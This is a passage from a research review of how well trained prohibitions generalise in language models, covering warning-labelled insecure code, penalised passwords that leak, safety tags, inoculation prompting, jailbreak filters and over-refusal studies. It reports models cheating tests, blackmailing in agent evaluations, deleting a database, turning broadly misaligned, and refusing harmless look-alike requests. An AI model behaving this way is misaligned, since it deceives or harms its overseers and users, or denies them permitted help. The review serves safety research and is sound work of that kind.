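The difference between 76.7% and 83.3% is not statistically significant, but that doesn't prove the warnings had no effect. The paper doesn't state the number of outputs, but every rate for flawed code is a multiple of one-thirtieth, which is consistent with 30 outputs per row. If that is the number, the two rates differ by only two outputs, and the true effect of the warnings could be anything from a 27-point reduction to a 13-point increase. The rise from 16.7% to 76.7% is much too large to be due to chance, but the smaller differences in the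 table could be.

The model trained on warnings wrote them in every output, including the quarter or so that had no flaw. This is the best evidence that it had learned a format but not what the warnings referred to. This result is also puzzling, because Enkhbayar mixed clean code into the training data and describes the flawed code as a small fraction of it. A model that matched such a mixture would usually write clean code with no warning. Perhaps the clean code answered different kinds of request, but the paper doesn't explain this.

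To see how models represent the warnings, Enkhbayar examined a different model, Gemma-2-2B, with a *sparse autoencoder*. This tool breaks a network's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognizable pattern. One feature associated with running code reached 150 to 180 when the model wrote flawed code, with or without warnings, and stayed below 20 when it wrote secure code. A simple classifier trained to detect flawed code without warnings also detected it with warnings.

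Enkhbayar concludes that the model doesn't distinguish describing a flaw from committing it. But the model was writing flawed code in both cases, so features that respond to such code should be active in both. A programmer who understands the warning still recognizes the flawed code below it. The shared features don't rule out the possibility that other features respond to the warning.

### Attempts to undo the damage

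Enkhbayar tried 15 instructions in the prompt. Telling the model to write secure code, act as a security expert or reason about security first had no effect. Telling it that security didn't matter raised the rate of flawed code from 7% to 20%. Telling it that its training might be compromised lowered the rate to 0%, so the abstract's statement that prompting doesn't fix the problem is too strong. However, Enkhbayar doesn't explain why these tests start from 7% instead of 76.7%. If each test used 30 outputs, the fall from 7% to 0% would be a difference of two flawed outputs.

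Setting four of the suspect features to zero while the model wrote code left the rate at 88%. Training the model further with those features held at zero lowered the rate to 0%, with a modest loss on a general programming test. Enkhbayar infers that the association is deeply encoded in the model's weights. The paper doesn't report what the same training does when the features are left alone, so the training itself may have been enough to lower the rate.

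These experiments measured how often one small model wrote insecure code after a particular kind of training. Enkhbayar's broader claim, that current models learn associations and not prohibitions, is an interpretation. Enkhbayar acknowledges testing only small models and only code.

### Passwords the model learned from penalties

A penalty update doesn't reward the model for writing the bad text, but the model may still store that text in order to avoid it. Roger (2023), in *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text*, demonstrated this with invented passwords of 16 tokens, each drawn from a set of 26. The main model, Pythia-160M, has 160 million parameters. Training had three phases:

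1. The model learned to write random passwords after the word "regular".
2. DPO penalized 2,560 particular passwords after "regular", with random passwords as the preferred responses.
3. The model learned to write 95% of the penalized passwords after the word "reverse", while the penalties after "regular" continued.

The other 5%, or 128 passwords, appeared only as outputs to avoid. Yet after "reverse", the model at its best gave their tokens a probability of about 4.3%, which is 13% higher than the 3.8% expected by chance. Over 16 tokens, this makes a typical password about 7 times (1.13¹⁶) as likely as chance. The model would still guess it only about once in 6 × 10²¹ attempts.

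The information gets through because a model can't single out one string for a very low probability without storing something about it. Someone who could see the model's probabilities could recover a penalized password by looking for tokens with unusually low ones. In the third phase, the model learned to do something similar, writing after "reverse" what it had stored as forbidden after "regular". This carried over slightly to the passwords it had never been trained to write.

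Roger designed the setup to make this possible. The effect required both prefixes. It also required freezing half of the network during the second phase so that the model could recover the stored passwords in another context. (The paper is inconsistent about which half.) The effect appeared in all eight runs with Pythia-160M, but only in some of the other Pythia models, and only when Roger held out less than a quarter of the penalized passwords.

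Roger suggests that this kind of leak requires a model capable enough to generalize the reversal, so larger models might leak more. The later studies of warnings, tags and toxic text test different setups, so they don't establish whether this is true. The experiment is still a reason to remove real passwords from incident records before training on them, even when training only penalizes the records.

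### Tags that the developer controls

An association between a label and bad text can serve as a prohibition if the developer chooses the label. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained models with 124 million parameters from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens. They put a tag before each sentence or line of code to mark it as good or bad, and the models learned to predict all of the text, including the bad parts. To generate text, the researchers gave a model the "good" tag and let it continue.

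If 5% of the sentences in untagged data are offensive, a model that matches the data perfectly writes an offensive sentence 5% of the time. If the data is accurately tagged, such a model always writes an offensive sentence after the "bad" tag and never after the "good" one. In the experiment, tags lowered the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011. They also reduced leaks of personal information and violations of a Python style guide, with little loss of general language ability.

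Filtering out bad documents worked nearly as well and was slightly better on the style guide, but it reduced general ability more on the code and personal information tasks. The unlikelihood loss greatly reduced toxicity but hardly helped with the other two tasks. Korbak and colleagues used the same programs to assign the tags and to score the outputs, so anything those programs missed would not show up in the results. When another language model searched for prompts that would elicit bad text, the models' scores were still getting worse after ten rounds.

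The 2024 review *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* found limited research on how well such tagging works as models grow. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tried a version of it on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. They inserted a warning tag at random positions in unsafe text and never in safe text. When the model writes, their method compares several possible continuations at each step and discards the half most likely to lead to the tag.

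Maini and colleagues also rewrote harmful web pages to explain the dangers and turned the worst ones into refusals and moral lessons. The table shows the share of harmful requests the models complied with after further training on harmless math problems, which often weakens safety training.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
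| Safest text and rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0% |
| The same, plus tags and steering | 8.4% |

Training only on the safest text made the model less safe, probably because that text lacked examples of what the model needed to refuse. The rewritten pages resemble Enkhbayar's warnings, but the rewriting was meant to make every sentence safe to read on its own, whereas Enkhbayar left the flawed code intact. The last row adds both tags and steering, so it doesn't show the effect of the tags alone. When the researchers introduced the tags only in later fine-tuning, about 30% of harmful requests succeeded.

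A follow-up, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), started with safe text only and added the other material after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining. With tag-based steering, the models were safest when the tags were present from the start. Without steering, starting after 20% or 60% often worked best. Later starts also meant fewer tagged and rewritten examples, although safety didn't simply rise with their number.

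These methods need far more than ten incidents. Korbak and colleagues tagged billions of tokens automatically, and Maini and colleagues trained one of their safety classifiers on 10,000 texts that a language model had scored. Tags can teach a model to follow a distinction that someone can already make, but a developer with only a few failures may not yet have a classifier for it.

### Toxic text without tags

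Bad data can help even when the training text has no labels. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. They then tried several ways to reduce toxicity. One of these, steering, uses labeled examples to find directions in the model's internal activity that distinguish toxic text, then shifts the activity away from toxicity as the model writes. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of statements about minority groups.

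| Treatment | Clean data | With 10% toxic data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Training on toxic data made the model more toxic before any treatment, but it also made every treatment more effective. Li and colleagues found that models trained on this data represented toxicity more distinctly, which should let steering reduce toxicity with less effect on the model's other behavior. Strong steering still made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

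They also tested an earlier method that resembles a written warning. Each training text begins with a sentence labeling it toxic or non-toxic, and when the model is used, the prompt labels the post non-toxic. This method scored 19.0 on ToxiGen, less than half the untreated clean model's 41.4. On a second set of prompts, the labels hardly helped, with a score of 30.1 compared with 31.2. A label in plain words can therefore work much like a tag, but not reliably.

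### Reading bad text without learning to write it

*Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (Wang, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the harm comes from training a model to predict the bad tokens. The researchers continued training a billion-parameter model on data that included toxic Reddit posts. One version was trained to predict all of the text. Another could read the toxic sentences but was trained to predict only the harmless text around them. The second version wrote much less toxic text than the first and was better at recognizing it.

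In another experiment, models learned facts about fictional authors, and the researchers treated the authors' names as the forbidden output. After ordinary training, 34% of answers contained a name, and 28% were fully correct. When training ignored the names, only 4% contained one, and 21% were fully correct. Penalizing the names with the unlikelihood loss lowered the share of answers containing a name to 1.5%. In the Reddit experiment, however, that loss made the model worse at predicting harmless posts too.

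A developer could apply this to Enkhbayar's data by letting the model read the flawed code without training it to write any. The explanation would have to come after the code. If the warning comes first and nothing follows the code, the model never has to use the code to predict anything, so it learns nothing about the code. Neither paper tests this.

### Asking for the bad behavior during training

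A stranger method trains the model on bad outputs paired with prompts that explicitly ask for them. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2-7B on programs that cheat by passing only the test in the prompt. When the training prompts asked for such programs, the model cheated less on later prompts that didn't. With two of the four wordings tested for this request, it solved more problems correctly than before training, even though every training example was a cheat. Unrelated instructions worked much worse.

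*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025), a separate paper with the same main title, suggests that the request makes the bad output less surprising, so training has less to change. Training on the output pushes a token's score up as strongly as the log-probability penalty would push it down. If the request raises the token's probability from 0.1 to 0.9, the push falls from 0.9 to 0.1, which supports this explanation.

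This can't be the whole explanation, because the requests worked on Qwen-2-7B even though none of them made it cheat before training. In Wichers and colleagues' other tests, however, requests that elicited more of the bad behavior tended to work better. That could limit the method for models with safety training, since *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that such requests often failed to elicit harmful behavior, possibly because the models refused.

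Tan and colleagues also studied *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly in unrelated conversations. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts almost eliminated the wider misbehavior, but the model still wrote insecure code when that prompt was absent. They think the same effect explains an earlier finding that training on insecure code causes less misbehavior elsewhere when the user in the examples asks for the code for educational purposes. Training with warnings like Enkhbayar's could also reduce the wider misbehavior and still teach the model to write insecure code.

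Some disclaimers do block learning, but not selectively. *Rendering Data Unlearnable by Exploiting LLM Alignment Mechanisms* (Zhang and Sun, 2026) added disclaimers to training data that activate a model's existing safety behavior. Models trained on this data performed much worse, even on ordinary inputs. This helps protect data from unwanted training, but a developer who wants a narrow prohibition would get one that is too broad.

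### Which differences matter

The studies differ in several ways at once, so comparing their results can't show which difference matters.

| Study | Label in training | Trained to write the bad text? | Good examples | Steering at use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enkhbayar | Warnings around the code | Yes | Clean code | None in the main test |
| Korbak and colleagues | Tag before each segment | Yes | Good segments | "Good" tag |
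| Maini and colleagues | Tags scattered through the text | Yes | Rewritten pages, refusals | Avoids outputs likely to lead to the tag |
| Li and colleagues, main method | None | Yes | Clean text | Shifts internal activity |
| Wang and colleagues | None that the model sees | No | Harmless text nearby | None |
| Wichers and colleagues | Request in the prompt | Yes | None in the hardest test | Removes the request |

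Researchers have tested some of these differences directly. Wang and colleagues varied whether the model learned to write the bad text, and Li and colleagues compared the same models with and without steering. In the inoculation experiments, unrelated instructions worked much worse, so the meaning of the label matters.

The evidence on good examples is mixed. Refusals helped in *Safety Pretraining*, but Maini and colleagues added them to rewritten text, not to intact failures. Wichers and colleagues improved a model without any good examples. None of these studies compares the same label placed before and after the bad text, so it remains a conjecture that the label's position matters.

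The most plausible explanation of Enkhbayar's result is that the model had learned to write the warning itself. A direct test would keep the flawed and clean code the same but put the warnings in the prompts, where the model only reads them. Another version could tag the clean code as good and start every answer with that tag. If the model then wrote secure code, the original problem would be how Enkhbayar presented the warnings, not a general inability to learn from them.

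## Whether a trained prohibition reaches cases it was not shown

Suppose an agent permanently deleted a colleague's folder when someone asked it to free disk space, and its developer trained it not to do that again. The developer can test the prohibition on cases that differ from the incident to varying degrees.

| Level of transfer | Held-out case |
|---|---|
| New instance | The same request on another machine, where the agent could delete a different colleague's folder |
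| New wording | A request to "tidy up the project" |
| Variant of the same type | A chance to overwrite the folder with blank data instead of deleting it |
| New type of failure | A chance to send the colleague's private files to an outside address |

An agent can pass at one level and fail at the next. If it has learned only to avoid the delete command, it will pass on new instances and new wordings but may still overwrite the folder. Whether it should pass the last test depends on what the developer meant to forbid, since a ban on destroying data doesn't cover leaking it. Every level should also include permitted cases that resemble the forbidden ones, such as deleting a folder with its owner's approval.

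### What a clean result supports

If a model fails each trial with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so the bound is about 3/n. For 300 clean trials, this gives the earlier figure of about 1%. An agent that meets 1,000 such situations a day could still fail in almost 10 of them. To support a rate below 1 in 10,000, the developer would need about 30,000 clean trials. One failure in 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6%.

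Ten answers to each of 30 requests don't count as 300 independent trials, because a model that refuses a request once will probably refuse it again. Three hundred results without a failure on new instances also don't establish an upper limit on how often the agent fails on variants.

Developers can also spoil a test by training on cases that closely resemble it. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that such training made its models take harmful actions, such as blackmail, less often in tests of AI agents, but did not reduce misbehavior on held-out automated audits. Anthropic considers this kind of training risky because it makes misbehavior harder to detect without making it much rarer.

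*Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that misbehavior can also survive in contexts that the usual tests leave out. After inoculation prompting, for example, DeepSeek-V3.1 misbehaved 18.4% of the time when the prompt from its training appeared again, which a test without that prompt could have missed.

### One observed attack of each type

The closest study of how many failures are enough is about *jailbreaks*, techniques for getting a model to give harmful answers despite its safety training. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) used one successful jailbreak of each of six types to train a language model as a filter that blocks jailbreaks before they reach the main model. Averaged over three main models, the filter reduced the success rate of new attacks by 99.6% for the same types and by 93.6% for variants of those types.

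But the filter trained on many more examples than the six observed attacks. For each type of attack, a 70-billion-parameter language model summarized the observed attack's strategy and wrote up to 1,000 imitations with other harmful goals. The researchers then added an equal number of harmless requests, bringing the total to between 10,000 and 12,000 examples. When they replaced the imitations with copies of the observed attacks, about 12% of test attacks succeeded, compared with 1.3% with all the imitations. Much of what the filter learned therefore came from the larger model's ability to recognize and reuse a strategy.

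Peng and colleagues also tried a simpler defense, in which a language model wrote text patterns to match the attacks. With one example per type, these patterns cut the success rate of new attacks of the same types to less than a fifteenth of what it had been. On variants, the patterns lost much more of their effect than the trained filter did.

All the variants were modifications of known types, and the researchers did not leave a whole type out of training. Each test set was built around only 100 harmful goals, so even blocking every attack of one type would support only an attack success rate below 3%. The trained filter refused only slightly more ordinary requests than before, but those requests came from everyday conversations with ChatGPT and probably included few that closely resembled harmful ones.

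The approach also needs someone to notice a first successful attack. Peng and colleagues say it may be inadequate where a single harmful output can do great damage.

Without imitations, a model learns much less from a similar number of real attacks. Kang, Dabas and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model-Native Skills*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model directly on 50 to 100 attacks, along with ordinary examples. They picked the attacks from a collection of 1,494, either at random or for coverage, by repeatedly adding the attack farthest from those already chosen, as measured by the model's internal activity. The table shows how many requests the model explicitly refused in two tests of about 2,000 adversarial requests each.

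| Attacks in training | First test, random choice | First test, chosen for coverage | Second test, random choice | Second test, chosen for coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 125 | 141 | 169 | 174 |
| 60 | 376 | 388 | 363 | 382 |
| 100 | 461 | 498 | 905 | 940 |

Choosing attacks for coverage increased refusals every time, but by at most 37. The number of attacks mattered far more. In the first test, ten additional attacks more than doubled the refusals, a jump like the one Hamdan and Yuret saw between 64 and 128 wrong answers. Even with 100 attacks, the model explicitly refused only about a quarter of the requests in the first test and half in the second.

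### Leaving out a whole category

Researchers can test transfer to new types of failure by removing a whole category of harm from the training data. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) began with a 7-billion-parameter model trained only to be helpful. They trained copies of it on 500 ordinary examples and 500 safe responses to harmful requests. For some copies, the safe responses covered many kinds of harm, while for others they covered only harassment or only illegal acts. The researchers removed any harassment examples that also involved weapons and any illegal-act examples that also involved misinformation.

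An AI system had written the safe responses under one of four sets of principles, each based on a different ethical outlook. The table shows the share of HarmBench requests that received a harmful answer, averaged over the four sets.

| Safe responses in training | All requests | Chemical and biological | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 98% | 91% |
| Many kinds of harm | 9% | 10% | 9% |
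| Harassment only | 25% | 39% (held out) | 27% |
| Illegal acts only | 13% | 9% | 20% (held out) |

Narrow training carried over only partly to the held-out categories. Copies trained on harassment gave harmful answers about chemical and biological dangers less than half as often as the original model, but about four times as often as copies with varied training. Because every copy had 500 safe responses, the gap between narrow and varied training reflects the variety of those responses.

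The categories overlap somewhat. One of the "chemical and biological" requests asks where to buy party drugs, which has little to do with weapons. Some samples are also small. One copy gave no harmful answers about harassment, but that category has only 21 requests, each asked five times. The upper bound on the failure rate is about 3% if all 105 answers are independent, but 13% if the five answers to each request always agree.

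HarmBench contains no harmless requests, so a model that had only become reluctant to answer would also score well. Other results suggest that the models learned more than reluctance. After training on harassment examples written from a duty-based outlook, a copy of the model agreed with 96% of statements typical of duty-based ethics, up from 63%. Training on examples that judged acts by their consequences instead lowered agreement to 32%. Del Pinal and colleagues think that narrow examples can bring out a whole character that the model learned in pretraining. If so, a few examples of failure would generalize most broadly when they fit a character the model has already learned.

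Narrow training that makes a model worse also transfers only partially. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) used the original model's internal activity to measure how far various prompts were from the harmful training data. The farther a prompt was, the less the training affected the response. If safety training works the same way, a developer could use this distance to find held-out cases where a prohibition is likely to fail.

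A model trained on some categories of harm can also help a developer screen training data for a category it was not shown. In *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), a deliberately unsafe model helps select which tokens another model should learn from. The researchers trained the unsafe model on harmful examples from every category except privacy, then added harmful privacy examples to the other model's data. The token selection still kept the other model much safer than standard training did.

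### Bare refusals and surface cues

A model can also apply a prohibition to harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as "Where can I shoot a good photo?" In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) studied which part of a typical refusal causes this. Most refusals in safety training begin with a stock statement, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", and then give a reason. Kim and Kim trained four pretrained models on 1,024 ordinary examples plus 256 to 2,048 harmful requests, each paired with the stock statement, the reason, or both.

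The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The look-alikes come from XSTest and the harmful requests from a collection called MaliciousInstruct.

| Response in training | Look-alikes answered, 256 examples | Look-alikes answered, 2,048 examples | Harmful requests answered, 256 examples | Harmful requests answered, 2,048 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement only | 48% | 16% | 2% | 0% |
| Reason only | 71% | 70% | 6% | 0% |
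| Both | 39% | 35% | 2% | 1% |

Training one model on eight times as many bare refusals hardly reduced its harmful answers but made it refuse most harmless look-alikes. The other three models also answered fewer look-alikes as the number of bare refusals grew, though the drop was smaller. Training on reasons alone led to the fewest mistaken refusals in all four models at every training set size, although three of them made somewhat more of these mistakes with more examples.

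Specific reasons worked better than vague ones. Llama answered 80% of the harmless look-alikes when the reasons named the requested act, as in "Counterfeiting money is illegal", and 66% when they referred only to "this kind of behavior".

Part of the problem is that the stock statement is always the same. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" before every reason, the share of look-alikes answered fell from 71% to 44%, even though the phrase has nothing to do with refusing. The share was 39% with a single refusal statement and 55% with 15 different ones. A fixed opening seems to make it easy for a model to associate risky-sounding words with one response.

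They tested this association by using the refusal statement only when a request contained a particular word. When the word was "shoot", the share of harmless requests about shooting that the model answered fell from 88% to 72%. When the statement was tied to another word, the share stayed at 88% or higher. The results for "money" were less clear. Tying the statement to that word lowered the share of harmless requests about money that the model answered from 60% to 36%, but tying it to any of the other words also lowered it, to 42%. Refusal statements therefore seem to have a general effect as well as one specific to the word.

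Kim and Kim's tests also show how much harder new wordings can be. With 256 examples and reasons alone, Llama answered 2% to 6% of plainly worded harmful requests, but an average of 20% on four collections with more varied or misleading wordings. With bare statements, it answered 25% on those collections, even though it also mistakenly refused more requests.

### Reflecting before refusing

A model can keep the refusal statement and avoid much of this problem if the reasoning comes first. In *Think Before Refusal*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained 15 pretrained models on 1,800 ordinary examples and 200 harmful requests. They paired each harmful request with a refusal in one version, and with a short reflection on the request followed by a refusal in the other.

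Reflection reduced mistaken refusals. With reflections written by GPT-4, Llama-2-70B answered 96% of the look-alikes in XSTest, compared with 64% without reflections, and still answered no more than 1% of harmful requests. Reflections the models wrote themselves helped less, and in some cases they slightly increased the share of harmful requests answered. Gemma-2-9B, for example, answered 10% of the requests in one harmful set instead of 7%.

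Every reflection in the training data led to a refusal, yet the models learned to reflect on a look-alike and then answer it. They probably judged these requests with an ability they already had from pretraining. Kim and Kim's results also suggest that the position of the stock statement matters. Llama answered 39% of look-alikes when the statement came at the beginning of the response and 60% when it came at the end.

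### Judging the answer instead of the request

Refusal training teaches a model which requests to refuse, but the harm usually comes from the answer. For example, *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3, which had refusal training, fully answered a technical question about pyrotechnics but refused a request for the same information in more suspicious wording.

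Their alternative, *safe completion*, rewards the model according to its answer:

reward = helpfulness × safety.

A response's score is its helpfulness multiplied by its safety, each rated from 0 to 1. A detailed but dangerous answer might score 1 × 0 = 0, and a bare refusal 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. A response that explains the risk and suggests a safe alternative might score 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. Safe alternatives count as helpful, so the model can score higher by giving the permitted part of an answer than by refusing.

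The researchers trained two models that differed only in whether they used refusal training or safe completion, and tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion model gave safer answers when the user's intent was unclear, and the two models were about equally safe when the intent was clearly harmless or malicious. The safe-completion model's unsafe answers also tended to be less harmful.

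The safe-completion model's safe answers to malicious requests scored more than one point higher for helpfulness than the other model's, on a scale from 1 to 4. Part of that gain comes from the scale, which scores a bare refusal as 1 and general safety advice as 2. Human reviewers' ratings are better evidence because the reviewers judged the answers without seeing OpenAI's policy. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, compared with 87% of the other model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model's in 30%.

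These tests cover many new instances and wordings, but the researchers did not hold out a category of harm from training. The method seems well suited to agents, since a request to free disk space, for example, is harmless and only some of the commands that could fulfill it are forbidden. But a developer would need a reliable way to score those commands, and ten incident reports don't provide one.

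### Written rules and examples

The same examples can teach different rules, depending on what a model has read beforehand. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes *model spec midtraining*, a stage between pretraining and training on examples in which the model reads synthetic documents about how it should behave and why. In one demonstration, two models trained on identical examples of cheese preferences. One had first read documents that attributed these preferences to affordability, and the other had read documents that attributed them to support for America. Each model then generalized according to the value in its documents.

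The documents served as a prior, favoring one of several rules that fit the examples equally well. A developer with two incidents could use such documents to explain that the prohibition is about approval, not production. According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, this kind of training also led models to follow their intended values more closely in situations the training had not included.

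Training examples can also include reasons. Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, a summary of Anthropic's research from May 2026, describes a test that tempts a model to commit blackmail. Training on good responses lowered the rate of blackmail from 22% to 15%. When the same responses included ethical reasoning, the rate fell to 3%.

A lower rate of forbidden behavior on one test could come from training that resembles the test, so improvement after training on very different material is stronger evidence that a prohibition reaches new cases. Clauday reports that 3 million tokens of conversations about users' ethical dilemmas helped as much as 85 million tokens that imitated the test scenarios. Anthropic also found that documents about its principles for Claude and stories about AI systems behaving admirably improved the model's behavior, even though they looked nothing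 like its tests.

A developer can also skip the examples and write the rule into the model's instructions, but that isn't always enough. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database had a written rule against destructive commands. Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, trained five models to follow whatever written principles they receive. Each model drafts a response, criticizes it in light of the principles, and revises it if necessary. The researchers drew the training principles at random from a pool of 125 so that the models would learn to apply principles in general instead of memorizing a fixed set.

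The researchers then tested the models on 16 principles that had not appeared in training. An AI judge preferred the trained models' answers in 82.5% to 94.7% of comparisons with models that had only received the principles as instructions. The trained models also won 66.8% to 86.9% of comparisons with models that were told to criticize and revise their drafts but not trained to do so. They kept an advantage on medical and financial principles, which were unlike those in training.

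Winning a comparison doesn't show that an answer obeys a prohibition, since both answers may break the rule or neither may. Many of the principles also concern tone, such as being friendly, and are far less strict than a ban on deleting data. Bell and colleagues found fewer serious violations in a separate analysis. Under this approach, a developer with a short record of failures has to work out how to write a general prohibition instead of how to train one, and several rules may still fit the failures alone.
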